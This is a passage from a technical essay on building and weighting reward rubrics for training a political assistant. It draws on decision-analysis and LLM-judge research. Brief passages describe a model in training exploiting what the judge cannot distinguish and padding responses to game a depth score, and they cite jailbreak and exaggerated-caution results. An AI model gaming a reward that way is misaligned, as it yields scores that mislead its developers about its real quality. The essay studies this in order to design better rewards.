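| Same meaning | "Fair statement" and "puts each case as its supporters would" | Merge them or keep the clearer wording |
| Means and end | "Checks the latest figures" and accuracy | Score the end and keep the means as a grading note |
| Common cause | Accuracy and answering the question, because stronger models do better at both | Keep both, with the weights people chose |
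| The judge | Two criteria that both score high when a response reads smoothly | Repair the scoring, then measure the correlation again |

To tell these apart, the developer can try to write responses that meet one criterion but not the other. This is easy for fair statement and equal depth. One response might spend three paragraphs on each side of the minimum wage debate but caricature the case against it. Another might state both cases in terms their supporters accept but give one more space because it takes longer to explain. The two criteria therefore differ in meaning, even if their scores agree closely.

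The developer can then ask stakeholders to compare two equally fair responses, only one of which develops both sides in equal depth. If they see no reason to prefer that response, they care about equal depth only as a sign of fairness, and it should not earn points of its own. If they do prefer it, they value equal depth for itself. The developer can also use the test responses to check the judge. If a response that caricatures one side scores high on fair statement, the judge is partly causing the double counting.

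### Correlations in the Swiss wastewater data

Several of these explanations can apply within one dataset. A planning project near Zürich compared 13 options for a region's wastewater system on 19 objectives, and Marttunen and colleagues later used the scores to see whether statistics could help shorten such a list. All 13 options scored the same on one objective, keeping biocides out of groundwater, so it could not correlate with any of the others. The other 18 objectives form 153 pairs.

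Fifteen pairs of objectives had a correlation above 0.8. Four objectives all had correlations of at least 0.9 with one another: few sewer failures, enough drainage capacity, few infections from direct contact with wastewater, and little space taken up on users' property. Saving space and avoiding infections are different goals, but they probably correlate because some options put small treatment plants in people's homes, where they take up room and can infect whoever maintains them. Sewer failures and drainage capacity are partly means, since both affect several other objectives in the researchers' means-ends network. A rule that merged objectives with correlations of 0.9 or more would have combined all four.

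The planners had also built each option from a menu of measures, which produced groups of options that did well or badly on many objectives at once. A reward designer can create the same pattern by accident. If half the test responses come from a strong model and half from a weak one, most desirable qualities will correlate, because the strong model is better at most of them. It is safer to calculate the correlations separately for each model and among responses to the same prompt.

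Fifty-nine pairs had a correlation above 0.4, and 20 had one below −0.4. With only 13 options, about 27 of 153 unrelated pairs would pass 0.4 in one direction or the other by chance, though hardly any would pass 0.8. Individual moderate correlations are therefore unreliable here, and Marttunen and colleagues warn that chance correlations become more likely as the number of comparisons grows.

If two objectives correlate positively, moving weight from one to the other changes the ranking little, because the same options do well on both. The large majority of pairs correlated positively, which suggests that the ranking does not depend much on any single objective, and it stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed six. Negative correlations show where people have to choose between objectives. Low cost had a correlation of about −0.9 with drainage capacity, avoiding sewer failures and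 keeping nutrients out of groundwater. Marttunen and colleagues recommend extra questions about such trade-offs, especially when the two objectives sit in different branches of the hierarchy, where nobody would otherwise compare them directly. The developer of the political assistant should also spend more time on a negative correlation, say between answering the question and avoiding advocacy, than on most positive ones.

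Principal component analysis examines all the pairs together. It replaces the criteria with components, each a weighted sum of the criteria. The first component is the combination on which the options differ most. Each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the Swiss data, the first component contrasted low cost, energy efficiency, flexibility and citizens' influence on decisions with most of the other objectives, and two of the 13 options stood clearly apart on it.

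The three invented criteria are simple enough to work out by hand. If each has a variance of 1, the components are:

- fair statement and equal depth together: variance 1.9, or 63% of the total;
- accuracy: variance 1.0, or 33%;
- the difference between fair statement and equal depth: variance 0.1, or 3%.

Two components keep 97% of the variation, but the remaining 3% includes the variation that identifies responses which give both sides equal room and caricature one of them. Reducing the three criteria to two would lose it. Such responses are rare in this sample, and a component's share of the variance depends on how much responses differ, whether or not anyone minds the difference. Marttunen and colleagues found it difficult to decide which objectives to keep from the statistics alone, and treat the statistics as a starting point for discussion.

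### When the judge creates the overlap

Most of the Swiss scores were engineering estimates of physical quantities, such as kilowatt-hours or pipe failures per year. When a language model scores a response for style and correctness, one judgement can much more easily affect the other. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare answers to the 500 user queries in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The models scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with an explicit instruction not to mix them. Averaged over the four models, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

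The judges may not be responsible for all of this overlap. The definitions of correctness and conciseness both included the statement that short answers typically score higher, so some of it was in the wording. The answers also came from models with very different abilities, including GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and a model that can barely write a coherent sentence will fail on most criteria at once. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score some of the criteria in isolation, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. That result would fit whether the overlap came from the judges or from the answers. The judges, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are also much less capable than current models.

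Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, does more to separate the judge's influence on scores from real differences in quality. Researchers who study human ratings use the term "halo effect" when a general impression influences the separate scores. Twelve newer judges, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, marked 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the judge. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so these correlations alone don't establish a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, then correlated what was left over. The remaining correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

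Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether trained people do any better. A first comparison, which used different essays for judges and humans, suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as humans. In a second comparison, judges and people scored the same traits on two sets of English essays, and no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 in one calculation and 0.36 to 0.59 in the other, so a developer can't use another study's threshold for acceptable halo.

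Scoring each criterion in a separate call partly remedies this. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency separately, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges assess one criterion at a time by default for the same reason. For the political assistant, this means four calls per response instead of one. Averaging several runs of the same call would not do the same job, because Sunkavalli found that it made scores more stable but not more accurate.

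Scoring by a judge can make even tests of different things look similar. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, finds that scoring by a language-model judge predicts similarity between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept does. The result held when the researchers switched to a different default judge and rescored four of the benchmarks.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) suggests a more direct check, making a minimal edit that changes the quality in question and seeing whether the verdict changes. To test a pair of criteria this way, the developer can take a response that treats both sides well, replace one argument with a straw man of the same length and detail, and score both versions. The score for fair statement should fall and the score for equal depth should stay the same. If both fall, the judge is probably producing some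 of the correlation. Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence, because scorers blind to the relevant quality could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. This matters for a reward because, according to the paper, the model in training may exploit whatever the judge cannot distinguish.

Noisy scoring can hide an overlap as well as create one, because random errors pull correlations towards zero. Feuer and colleagues allow for this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares agreement between two criteria with agreement within each:

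HTMT = r(A,B) / √(r(A,A) × r(B,B))

Here r(A,B) is the average absolute correlation between items that measure criterion A and items that measure criterion B. The other two terms are the average absolute correlations among the items within each criterion. A ratio above 0.85 is a common warning sign. Suppose the developer writes several grading questions for each criterion, and the average correlation is 0.6 within fair statement, 0.5 within equal depth and 0.5 between the two. The ratio is 0.5/√0.30, or 0.91. Although the correlation between the criteria is only 0.5, scores on questions about different criteria correlate almost as strongly as scores on questions about the same criterion.

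### Selecting a few principles from a long list

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used correlations to shorten lists of principles for constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model chooses between responses according to written principles. It gathered 495 items from AI research, public input and psychology, and narrowed them to 185 principles. For each principle, a small model, Llama-3-8B, chose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in total. Principles that tended to produce the same choices counted as related.

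The researchers first used a redundancy analysis to remove principles that largely duplicated others. They then built a network in which each principle was a point and correlations formed the links, and used an algorithm to sort the points into six clusters. They repeated this on 500 resampled versions of the data and kept the 14 of the 185 principles that consistently fell into the same cluster and had reasonably strong links to others.

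The same procedure reduced a set of 58 Anthropic principles to 15, and the researchers trained one model on each set. The model trained on the shorter set was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards (0.679 against 0.580). It was slightly less prone to exaggerated caution (0.390 against 0.420, where lower is better) but slightly worse at handling attempts at misuse (0.688 against 0.700). Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. On these tests, at least, removing about three quarters of the principles did little harm.

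The method is riskier when the target is contested. Every correlation comes from one small judge, whose choices matched people's only 57.8% of the time on average, when guessing would match about half. A better judge might separate principles that this one treated alike. The method also prefers principles with many strong links to others, so it can eliminate an unusual one even if no other principle expresses what a minority wants.

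*Auto-Rubric* (2025) instead looks for overlap in the wording of criteria. A language model derives criteria from preference data, and another step turns the text of each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The algorithm then picks a subset, up to a fixed size, whose vectors span the largest possible volume. A near-duplicate adds very little volume because its vector points in almost the same direction as one already in the set. This continues batch by batch until the set stops changing, and the method then groups the remaining criteria under broader headings.

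Comparing vectors of the criteria's text can catch criteria with the same meaning before anyone has scored a response. It can't detect when scores on two criteria move together because they share a cause or because the judge confuses them, since neither shows in the wording. Sentences about the same subject also tend to have similar vectors, even when they contradict each other. "Take a position when asked" and "never take a position" might look redundant, and dropping one would settle a dispute between stakeholders without anyone noticing.

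### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, deliberately make the list longer and use weights to limit the double counting. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, goes through these steps for each prompt:

1. Propose: a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and writes a first set of criteria.
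2. Decompose: if more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, on the grounds that a criterion most responses meet does little to rank them.
3. Filter: the method discards any criterion that favours answers from a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o). A language model also removes criteria that substantially overlap with others.
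4. Repeat: decomposition and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. Reweight: the method estimates how the scores vary together and reduces the weight of criteria that correlate strongly.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics by counting how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the better of two responses. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has about 10,200 human preferences from a public chat site.

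| Criteria given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench (%) | PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written without seeing sample responses | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Recursive decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Judging with a naive rubric was less accurate than judging without one, and on JudgeBench it was below chance. Showing the model sample responses before it wrote the criteria gave the biggest improvement on that test, 24 points. Correcting for correlation ("whitening" in the table) scored 3.3 points higher than equal weights and 0.9 points higher than weights chosen by a model, though 0.9 points is only about three of the test's 350 pairs. The ordering is the same on the much larger PPE, so whitening probably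 does have a small advantage over equal weights.

A test of when to stop provides better evidence for the correction. When the researchers let the process run until 20 rejections, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitened ones, as one would expect if the later rounds mostly add near-duplicates. Whitened weights also helped in training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 77.9% on a test of general assistant skills before training, 81.3% after training with equal weights and 82.8% with whitened weights.

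The filter is a problem for the political assistant because it treats the stronger model's answer as the better one. Suppose GPT-4o tends to end with a recommendation, while the weaker model stops after stating both sides. The filter would then delete "No unrequested advocacy", because that criterion would favour the weaker model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity or certain refusals, and that the filter would penalise criteria that reward them. They advise switching the filter off for value-sensitive matters.

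Decomposition would also split safeguards, which most responses are supposed to meet. Most decent responses avoid telling people how to vote, for example, so the method would treat that criterion as too broad and split it. In the JudgeBench test, the average number of criteria per prompt rose from 7.4 to about 20. That is too many for stakeholders to weigh, so the decomposition would have to happen within the four broad criteria.

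### What whitening does to the weights

The correction comes from an upper limit on the probability that the weighted criteria pick the wrong response:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, and μ gives how strongly each criterion's verdicts lean towards the right answer on average. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each criterion's errors on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The numerator is the combined signal and the denominator is the combined noise. Independent errors partly cancel, but they cancel less as the correlation between them rises. If m criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and each pair of errors has the correlation ρ, together they are as informative as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. For example, twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.3 are as informative as about three independent ones.

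If μ were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Finding μ requires a set of right answers, so in practice one has to assume something about it. Assuming that all the criteria are equally informative gives the weights Σ⁻¹1, where 1 is a list of ones. Shen and colleagues instead assume that the signal is spread evenly after whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations. This gives the weights Σ^(−1/2)1, which correct less strongly for the correlations.

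In the invented example, the eigenvalue for fair statement and equal depth moving together is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Whitening therefore gives each of them a raw weight of 1/√1.9, or 0.73, and the full inverse gives 1/1.9, or 0.53. Accuracy keeps a raw weight of 1 in both cases. Scaled so that the three weights add up to 100%, the results are:

| Weighting | Fair statement | Equal depth | Accuracy | Share of the correlated pair |
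|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 67% |
| Whitened, Σ^(−1/2)1 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 40.8% | 59% |
| Full inverse, Σ⁻¹1 | 25.6% | 25.6% | 48.7% | 51% |

If the two criteria were the same, the right share for the pair would be 50%, so whitening removes less than half of the double counting. Whitening doesn't fully correct for near-perfect copies either. As the correlation approaches 1, k copies together count √k times as much as a single criterion, so four copies still get twice the weight of one.

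The full inverse gives better weights in this example but can give very bad ones in others. Suppose fair statement correlates at 0.7 with both equal depth and neutral wording, which correlate at only 0.2 with each other. Among these three, whitening gives fair statement 15% of the weight and the other two 43% each. The full inverse gives it −50% and the others 75% each, so a response would lose points for stating each side more fairly. Fair statement loses weight because it has the most in common with the other two, but that may be because it is what people care about and the other two are signs of it.

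The weights also depend on how much scores on each criterion vary. If a share p of responses passes a yes-or-no criterion that is uncorrelated with the others, its whitened weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). A criterion that 95% of responses pass therefore gets 2.3 times the weight of one that half pass. A developer may want this extra weight for a rare and serious fault such as electioneering, but an equally rare formatting slip would get it too.

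Another problem is that the formula for P(error) concerns correlated errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from the scores, without labels to show which were errors. Two criteria that both score the better response higher will also have correlated scores, so the method can reduce their weights even though both are right. When people disagree about the target, it may be impossible to say what counts as an error. The derivation assumes that each pair has one correct preference and that every criterion tends to favour it, but a criterion such as "declines to give an opinion" may favour one group's preference and go against another's.

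### When a correlated pair should keep its weight

Stakeholders who use the assistant to prepare for debates may prefer the more evenly developed of two equally fair responses, because they need material on both sides. If they consider fairness, depth and accuracy equally important, they want fairness and depth to have 67% of the weight together, and a formula that cuts this to 59% or 51% does not reflect their priorities. In the Swiss case, a household that loses cellar space and also catches an infection has suffered two losses, even if the two are closely correlated across the options. The developer should still check the weights people state, since people tend to give a concern more total weight when it is split into several entries, but a correlation across responses is not evidence that they did this.

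A correction that is justified at first can also become wrong during training. Fair statement and equal depth have a correlation of 0.9 because a model that takes trouble over both arguments usually gets both qualities right. A model in training may discover that padding the shorter side is easier than understanding it. Suppose padding raises a response's score for depth from 60 to 95 and lowers its score for fairness from 60 to 55. The effect on the reward depends on what the developer did about the correlation:

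- With all three criteria at equal weight, the reward rises by 10 points.
- With equal depth dropped as redundant and the other two at half the weight each, it falls by 2.5 points.
- With fair statement dropped instead, it rises by 17.5 points, and no score records the loss of fairness.

On the original responses it would have made little difference which of the two the developer dropped.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a training experiment in which scores improved more on some criteria than on others. The researchers used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Criteria for style, phrasing and format gained the most, while some of those for content and factual accuracy remained unmet. The researchers did not track correlations, but a developer who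 had merged style with factual accuracy because the two were correlated before training would have seen only the average improve.

Recalculating the weights during training only partly solves the problem. Yazdani and colleagues re-estimate their scoring model from the latest responses as training proceeds, which keeps the statistics up to date. But if padding reduced the correlation between fair statement and equal depth to 0.2, recalculating the whitened weights would raise the pair's share from 59% to 65% and cut accuracy's share from 41% to 35%, even though no stakeholder had changed their mind. It makes more sense to keep the weights people chose and treat a falling correlation as a reason to read the new responses.

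## Dropping and merging criteria, and measuring the loss

A list without duplicates can still be too long for people to weigh, and the developer then has to drop some criteria or merge them. A dropped criterion is no longer scored, so the developer needs to know whether its scores would have changed anything. Merging replaces two criteria with one broader criterion meant to cover both. Both concerns still affect the reward, but stakeholders no longer control how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

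### Would the best choice change?

Keeney and Raiffa, whose 1976 textbook is a standard work of MCDA, proposed asking the decision-maker, for each objective, whether leaving it out could change the best course of action. If not, the objective can be dropped. Marttunen and colleagues suspect that analysts rarely use this test because it is so hard to do in one's head. The decision-maker has to picture every option's scores, remove those for one objective and work out which option now comes out best.

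They developed relevancy analysis as a more manageable substitute. It rates each objective on its general importance and on how much the options differ on it, since an objective can affect the choice only if it matters and the options differ on it. Their questionnaire has five questions per objective. The first three cover the values at stake, the laws that protect them and how easily change does damage. Respondents then rate the objective's overall importance in light of those answers, and give the range between the best and worst options. The importance rating depends on values, while the range should be a matter of fact.

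The ratings for importance and range are each converted to a number: 0.25 for low, 0.50 for moderate, 0.75 for high and 1.00 for very high. Multiplying the two numbers gives the criterion's relevance, which is low up to 0.15, moderate up to 0.30, high up to 0.60 and very high above that. Suppose someone proposes consistent spelling as a criterion for the political assistant. If its importance is low and its range moderate, the product is 0.125, so its relevance is low and the developer can consider dropping it.

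Because the scale's lowest value is 0.25 and not 0, a very important objective comes out as moderately relevant even if all the options tie on it. The Swiss wastewater project had such an objective, keeping biocides out of groundwater, and no weight on it could have affected the ranking. Marttunen and colleagues therefore look at the two ratings as well as their product, and consider removing objectives with high importance but a low range.

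Stakeholders often resist removing these objectives because they want the things they care about in the analysis, even when the options don't differ on them. They may then give these objectives too much weight. Separate ratings let people record that groundwater matters to them without adding a column that doesn't affect the result. Marttunen and colleagues accept that a technically irrelevant objective can still be worth keeping to show everyone that the analysts considered it.

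A sensitivity check comes closer to Keeney and Raiffa's original test. In the Swiss case, the researchers started with equal weights and then set the weight of one objective at a time to 0 and to 0.25. A weight of 0 removes the objective, while 0.25 represents someone who cares about it a great deal, since the highest weight in most of 61 earlier studies was between 0.1 and 0.25. For 12 of the 18 objectives tested, neither change affected the order of the five leading options. The ranking was most sensitive to the weight on the time residents have to spend maintaining the system, and changing that weight moved the best option from first place to fourth.

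### Removing six objectives from the Swiss case

Marttunen and colleagues used relevance and sensitivity together to choose six objectives for removal:

- quality of management and operations;
- contamination of groundwater from leaking sewers;
- unnecessary roadworks;
- the yearly increase in costs;
- space taken up on users' property;
- efficient use of electricity.

They removed the first three objectives, then the last three instead, and finally all six. Each time, they scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1 and recalculated the ranking of the 13 options for each of the project's ten stakeholders. With all six objectives removed, the first and second options swapped for one stakeholder, and the third and fourth swapped for two. The top three stayed the same for the other seven.

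Some of this stability was to be expected. Four of the six objectives had low sensitivity under equal weights, so the researchers already knew that removing any one of those four would make little difference. Scores on most pairs of objectives also rose and fell together, which makes a ranking hard to change. But the six also included the yearly increase in costs, one of the three objectives to which the ranking was most sensitive, and electricity use, where options tended to do well if they did badly on other objectives. The stakeholders' weights also varied widely. The finding that nine of ten kept the same favourite is therefore meaningful.

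However, the analysis was retrospective, and nobody asked the ten stakeholders whether they would accept the shorter list. A single water engineer rated the relevance of all the objectives, and another person might have chosen a different six. The engineer also found some questions unsuitable for technical objectives such as flexibility. Rescaling the old weights assumes that people shown 13 objectives would have weighted them in the same proportions as people shown 19, which may be wrong. The analysis also used a fixed set of options, and this limitation matters most for a reward.

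Relevancy analysis can also support keeping a list as it is. In a Finnish study of peat extraction, 11 of 16 objectives had very high relevance. Only waterfowl hunting and flood risk had low relevance, and the original project had already removed both.

### How much a missing criterion costs

Counting changed winners does not show how much anyone loses. If the new favourite is almost as good as the old one, the mistake is cheap. Simulations of missing criteria measure the loss with the proportion of value lost:

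PVL = (V(best) − V(chosen)) / (V(best) − V(worst))

All three values come from the full list of criteria, and the chosen option is the one that scores highest on the shortened list. The PVL is 0 if that option is also the best on the full list, and 1 if it is the worst.

Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, describe a series of such simulations that Barron began with Kleinmuntz in 1986. The simulations ranked 15 American cities as places to live on nine attributes, including climate, housing and crime. Nearly every city was better than the others at something, and all the attributes had equal weight. Leaving out attributes caused substantial losses. Barron concluded that, for an important attribute, "using proxies is better than not measuring those attributes at all". A later version with Barrett used unequal weights. The losses were smaller if the list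 kept the most important attributes, but they became negligible only when it kept almost all of them.

Fasolo and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the cities. They simulated choices among 21 options with six attributes, varying the correlations between attributes and the weights, with 1,000 runs for each combination. They called a choice reasonable if its PVL was below 0.1. When every pair of attributes had a correlation of 0.5, one or two attributes were enough. When every pair had a correlation of −0.11, about as negative as six attributes can all be with one another, the most important attribute was enough if the weights were unequal. With equal weights, a reasonable choice needed five of the six. The same was true of a set of real digital cameras, whose attributes had an average correlation of zero.

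The unequal weights in this simulation were very unequal. Fasolo and colleagues calculated them from the rank order of the attributes:

wₖ = (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n) / n

For six attributes, the formula gives weights of 41%, 24%, 16%, 10%, 6% and 3%. The 41% weight helps explain why choosing by the top attribute alone often gives a good option. For four criteria, the formula gives 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, whereas the political assistant's weights are 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. The assistant's weights are closer to equal, so it is nearer to the case in which dropping criteria loses a lot. People who disagree about the target may also disagree about which criterion matters most.

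*Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* also shows why short lists are attractive. When all six attributes were used and were negatively correlated, about 20 of the 21 options were better than each rival on at least one attribute, so hardly any could be ruled out without a trade-off. With one attribute, a single option was best. Fasolo and colleagues count the removal of trade-offs as a benefit, because shoppers find conflict unpleasant and may put off buying, but for a contested target it can be a serious loss. If the developer deletes the criterion on electioneering, the people who object to electioneering still object, but the scores no longer show a conflict.

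The loss may also depend on how the developer asks for the weights. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) simulated people whose answers contained errors and who never saw some of the relevant attributes. The elicitation procedure affected how well the resulting models predicted preferences.

### Which trade-offs disappear

PVL requires a set of weights, which is awkward when the weights are in dispute. Brockhoff and Zitzler, in *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009), measure the loss without weights, using dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion. If neither option weakly dominates the other, the choice between them is a real trade-off. A good reduction should preserve these relations as far as possible.

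Vázquez, Fernández Torres and colleagues (2017), in *MILP Method for Objective Reduction in Multi-objective Optimization*, explain how to measure the damage. After removing some criteria, the analyst looks for every pair in which option x now weakly dominates option y. In each pair, the analyst checks how far y was ahead of x on any removed criterion. The largest lead found anywhere is the error, δ:

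δ = max (vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x))

Here i runs over the removed criteria, and δ is 0 if there is no such lead. In an example from Vázquez and colleagues, option B beats option A on two objectives, and A beats B by 0.4 on a third. Removing either of the first two objectives changes nothing, because each option is still better at something. Removing the third makes B look better on both remaining objectives, with an error of 0.4.

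The two invented answers about the minimum wage have the same structure. Response B scored higher than response A on accuracy, fair statement and answering the question, but told the user how to vote. The table below removes one criterion at a time, scales up the remaining weights and shows the new totals next to the error. All the numbers are invented.

| Criterion removed | Total of A | Total of B | Winner | Error δ (out of 100) |
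|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.50 | 81.25 | B | – |
| Accuracy | 80.77 | 73.85 | A | 0 |
| Fair statement of each side | 80.67 | 80.00 | A | 0 |
| No unrequested advocacy | 77.06 | 92.06 | B | 80 |
| Answering the question | 84.00 | 76.67 | A | 0 |

The two tests lead to opposite decisions on every criterion. By Keeney and Raiffa's test, the developer can drop only "no unrequested advocacy", because B wins with or without it. By the dominance test, that is the only criterion the developer has to keep, because without it B is at least as good as A on all the others, so no stakeholder could choose weights that favour A.

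The two tests give different results because Keeney and Raiffa's uses the current weights, while the dominance test also allows for people who would choose different ones. The winner matters more when the weights are settled and the task is to pick one option. If the weights are contested, a developer should be reluctant to drop or merge criteria in a way that leaves one group unable to express its preference. The size of the lead also matters in a reward, because many training algorithms reinforce a response more strongly when its lead is larger. Removing the advocacy criterion increases B's lead from 0.75 points to 15.

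Brockhoff and Zitzler formulated two versions of the reduction problem. One is to find the shortest list of criteria that keeps the error within a limit the analyst sets, and the other is to find the list of a set length that has the smallest error. Vázquez and colleagues solve both with integer programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices such as whether to keep a criterion. They also report the criticism that reductions based on principal components are not guaranteed to preserve the dominance relations, because they treat correlation as a measure of conflict.

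Because the error measure δ is a maximum, one badly scored response among thousands can determine it, and a reduction that misjudges one pair by 80 points gets the same δ as one that misjudges a thousand pairs by 80 points. Vázquez, Ruiz-Femenia and colleagues, in *MILP models for objective reduction in multi-objective optimization*, recommend adding up the errors instead, and offer another method that counts how many of the best available compromises disappear. δ also doesn't reflect importance, so 80 points of inconsistent spelling count as much as 80 points of electioneering, and it is best to calculate δ after relevancy analysis has removed the trivial criteria.

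### What merging does to a trade-off

A merged "neutrality" criterion that averages fair statement and restraint gives the same score to very different responses. The table compares it with separate weights for three invented responses, scored from 0 to 1:

| Fair statement | No unrequested advocacy | Merged, simple average | Separate, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
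| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average sets an exchange rate at which one point of fairness makes up for exactly one point of restraint. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a point of fairness makes up for 2.3 points of restraint. Either rate may be right, but stakeholders can see and dispute the weights, while the rate inside the average looks like a detail of the scoring. The rate is even harder to find if a judge model gives one overall mark for neutrality, because the judge may apply a different rate to every response. By the dominance measure, the merger has the largest possible error, because the first two responses now tie although each beats the other by a full point on one of the original criteria.

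Environmental engineers face this problem when they combine effects into one score. They often assess a process by its cost and a single environmental score, which combines effects such as acidification and ozone depletion using weights from a panel of experts. Vázquez and colleagues warn that using such a score can give different results from assessing the effects separately, and can change which options dominate. In the extreme case, the analyst converts every effect into money, which makes the best option easy to find but gives no information about the environmental or safety risk.

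Merging also tends to change how much weight the concerns receive in total. In the experiments that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed, people gave two objectives more total weight when they saw them separately than when they saw one broader objective that contained both. The political assistant had weights of 0.25 on fair statement and 0.15 on restraint. The next table compares these with two ways of merging them into a single neutrality criterion. One gives neutrality the full 0.40. The other assumes that stakeholders weigh the new label afresh and give it only 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 split between the other two criteria in proportion to their weights.

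| Version of the rubric | Weight behind fair statement | Weight behind restraint | Total of A | Total of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 0.25 | 0.15 | 80.50 | 81.25 |
| Merged, weight 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 81.50 | 78.00 |
| Merged, weight 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 80.08 | 82.25 |

The winner changes with each merger, even though nobody's views on politics or on either response have changed. The first merger makes A win because averaging moves weight from fairness to restraint. The second makes B win again because neutrality as a whole has lost weight.

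Merged criteria are also harder to score and, as Marttunen and colleagues note, harder to weigh, because people have to keep more in mind at once. Suppose neutrality combines fairness and avoiding advocacy, and two graders agree that a response scores 1 on fairness and 0 on avoiding advocacy. If one grader gives fairness 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, their neutrality scores will be 0.7 and 0.3. The graders disagree only about the weights, but the difference looks like careless grading.

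Merging is right when two criteria mean the same thing, because little is lost. Otherwise the developer can usually group them under a single heading, such as neutrality, for people to discuss, while the judge scores the parts separately and the formula gives each an explicit weight. Criteria that have value only when met together need different treatment, because no weighted sum can represent them.

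### HealthBench's 34 shared criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a well-known example of a short list agreed by experts. It uses criteria written by physicians to test how well language models respond in conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Dividing the total by the number of conversations gives only 9.7, probably because the total counts a criterion once even if many conversations share it.

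The short list has 34 consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found only 30 different wordings among them, because three criteria share one text and two other pairs each have a text in common. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, but 186 of them made the 60,896 published judgements on these criteria.

HealthBench has 34 shared criteria for behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as asking for missing context or referring emergencies. The other 48,000 each cover what one particular patient needs to hear, so the 34 do not summarise or replace them.

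Physicians still disagreed about whether a response met a consensus criterion in 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. Disagreement was highest for seeking context (30.0%) and lowest for hedging (19.2%). Borgohain and Mariathas found that only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement depended on which criterion the physicians were applying, so replacing a few badly worded criteria would not have helped much. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but they also accounted for only a small part of the variation.

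Attempts to clarify the wording have had little success. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the clauses on which judge models disagreed. This changed only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and agreement with the physicians did not detectably change (0.681 before and 0.659 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect). On two other datasets, rewriting undisputed clauses led to better agreement with people than rewriting disputed ones, although the difference could be due to chance. If merging has made a criterion vague, a developer should not count on a language model to make it clear again.

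Expert consensus also differs from relevance and dominance as a selection rule, because it keeps the criteria that most experts accept. This is sensible for emergency referrals, where a criterion that most physicians reject is probably a bad one. On disputed political questions, expert consensus has the same drawback as the agreement filter in Collective Constitutional AI.

Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot to decide how long their rubrics should be. Short rubrics missed the core of a case, and long ones spread the assessment over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the researchers settled on 30 for each of their 2,500 cases. About 42% of the criteria are unique to a single case. Even with 30 criteria per case, an average score can hide how differently two models perform. If one model meets 20 criteria in one case and none in another, and a second model meets 10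 in both, each averages 33%.

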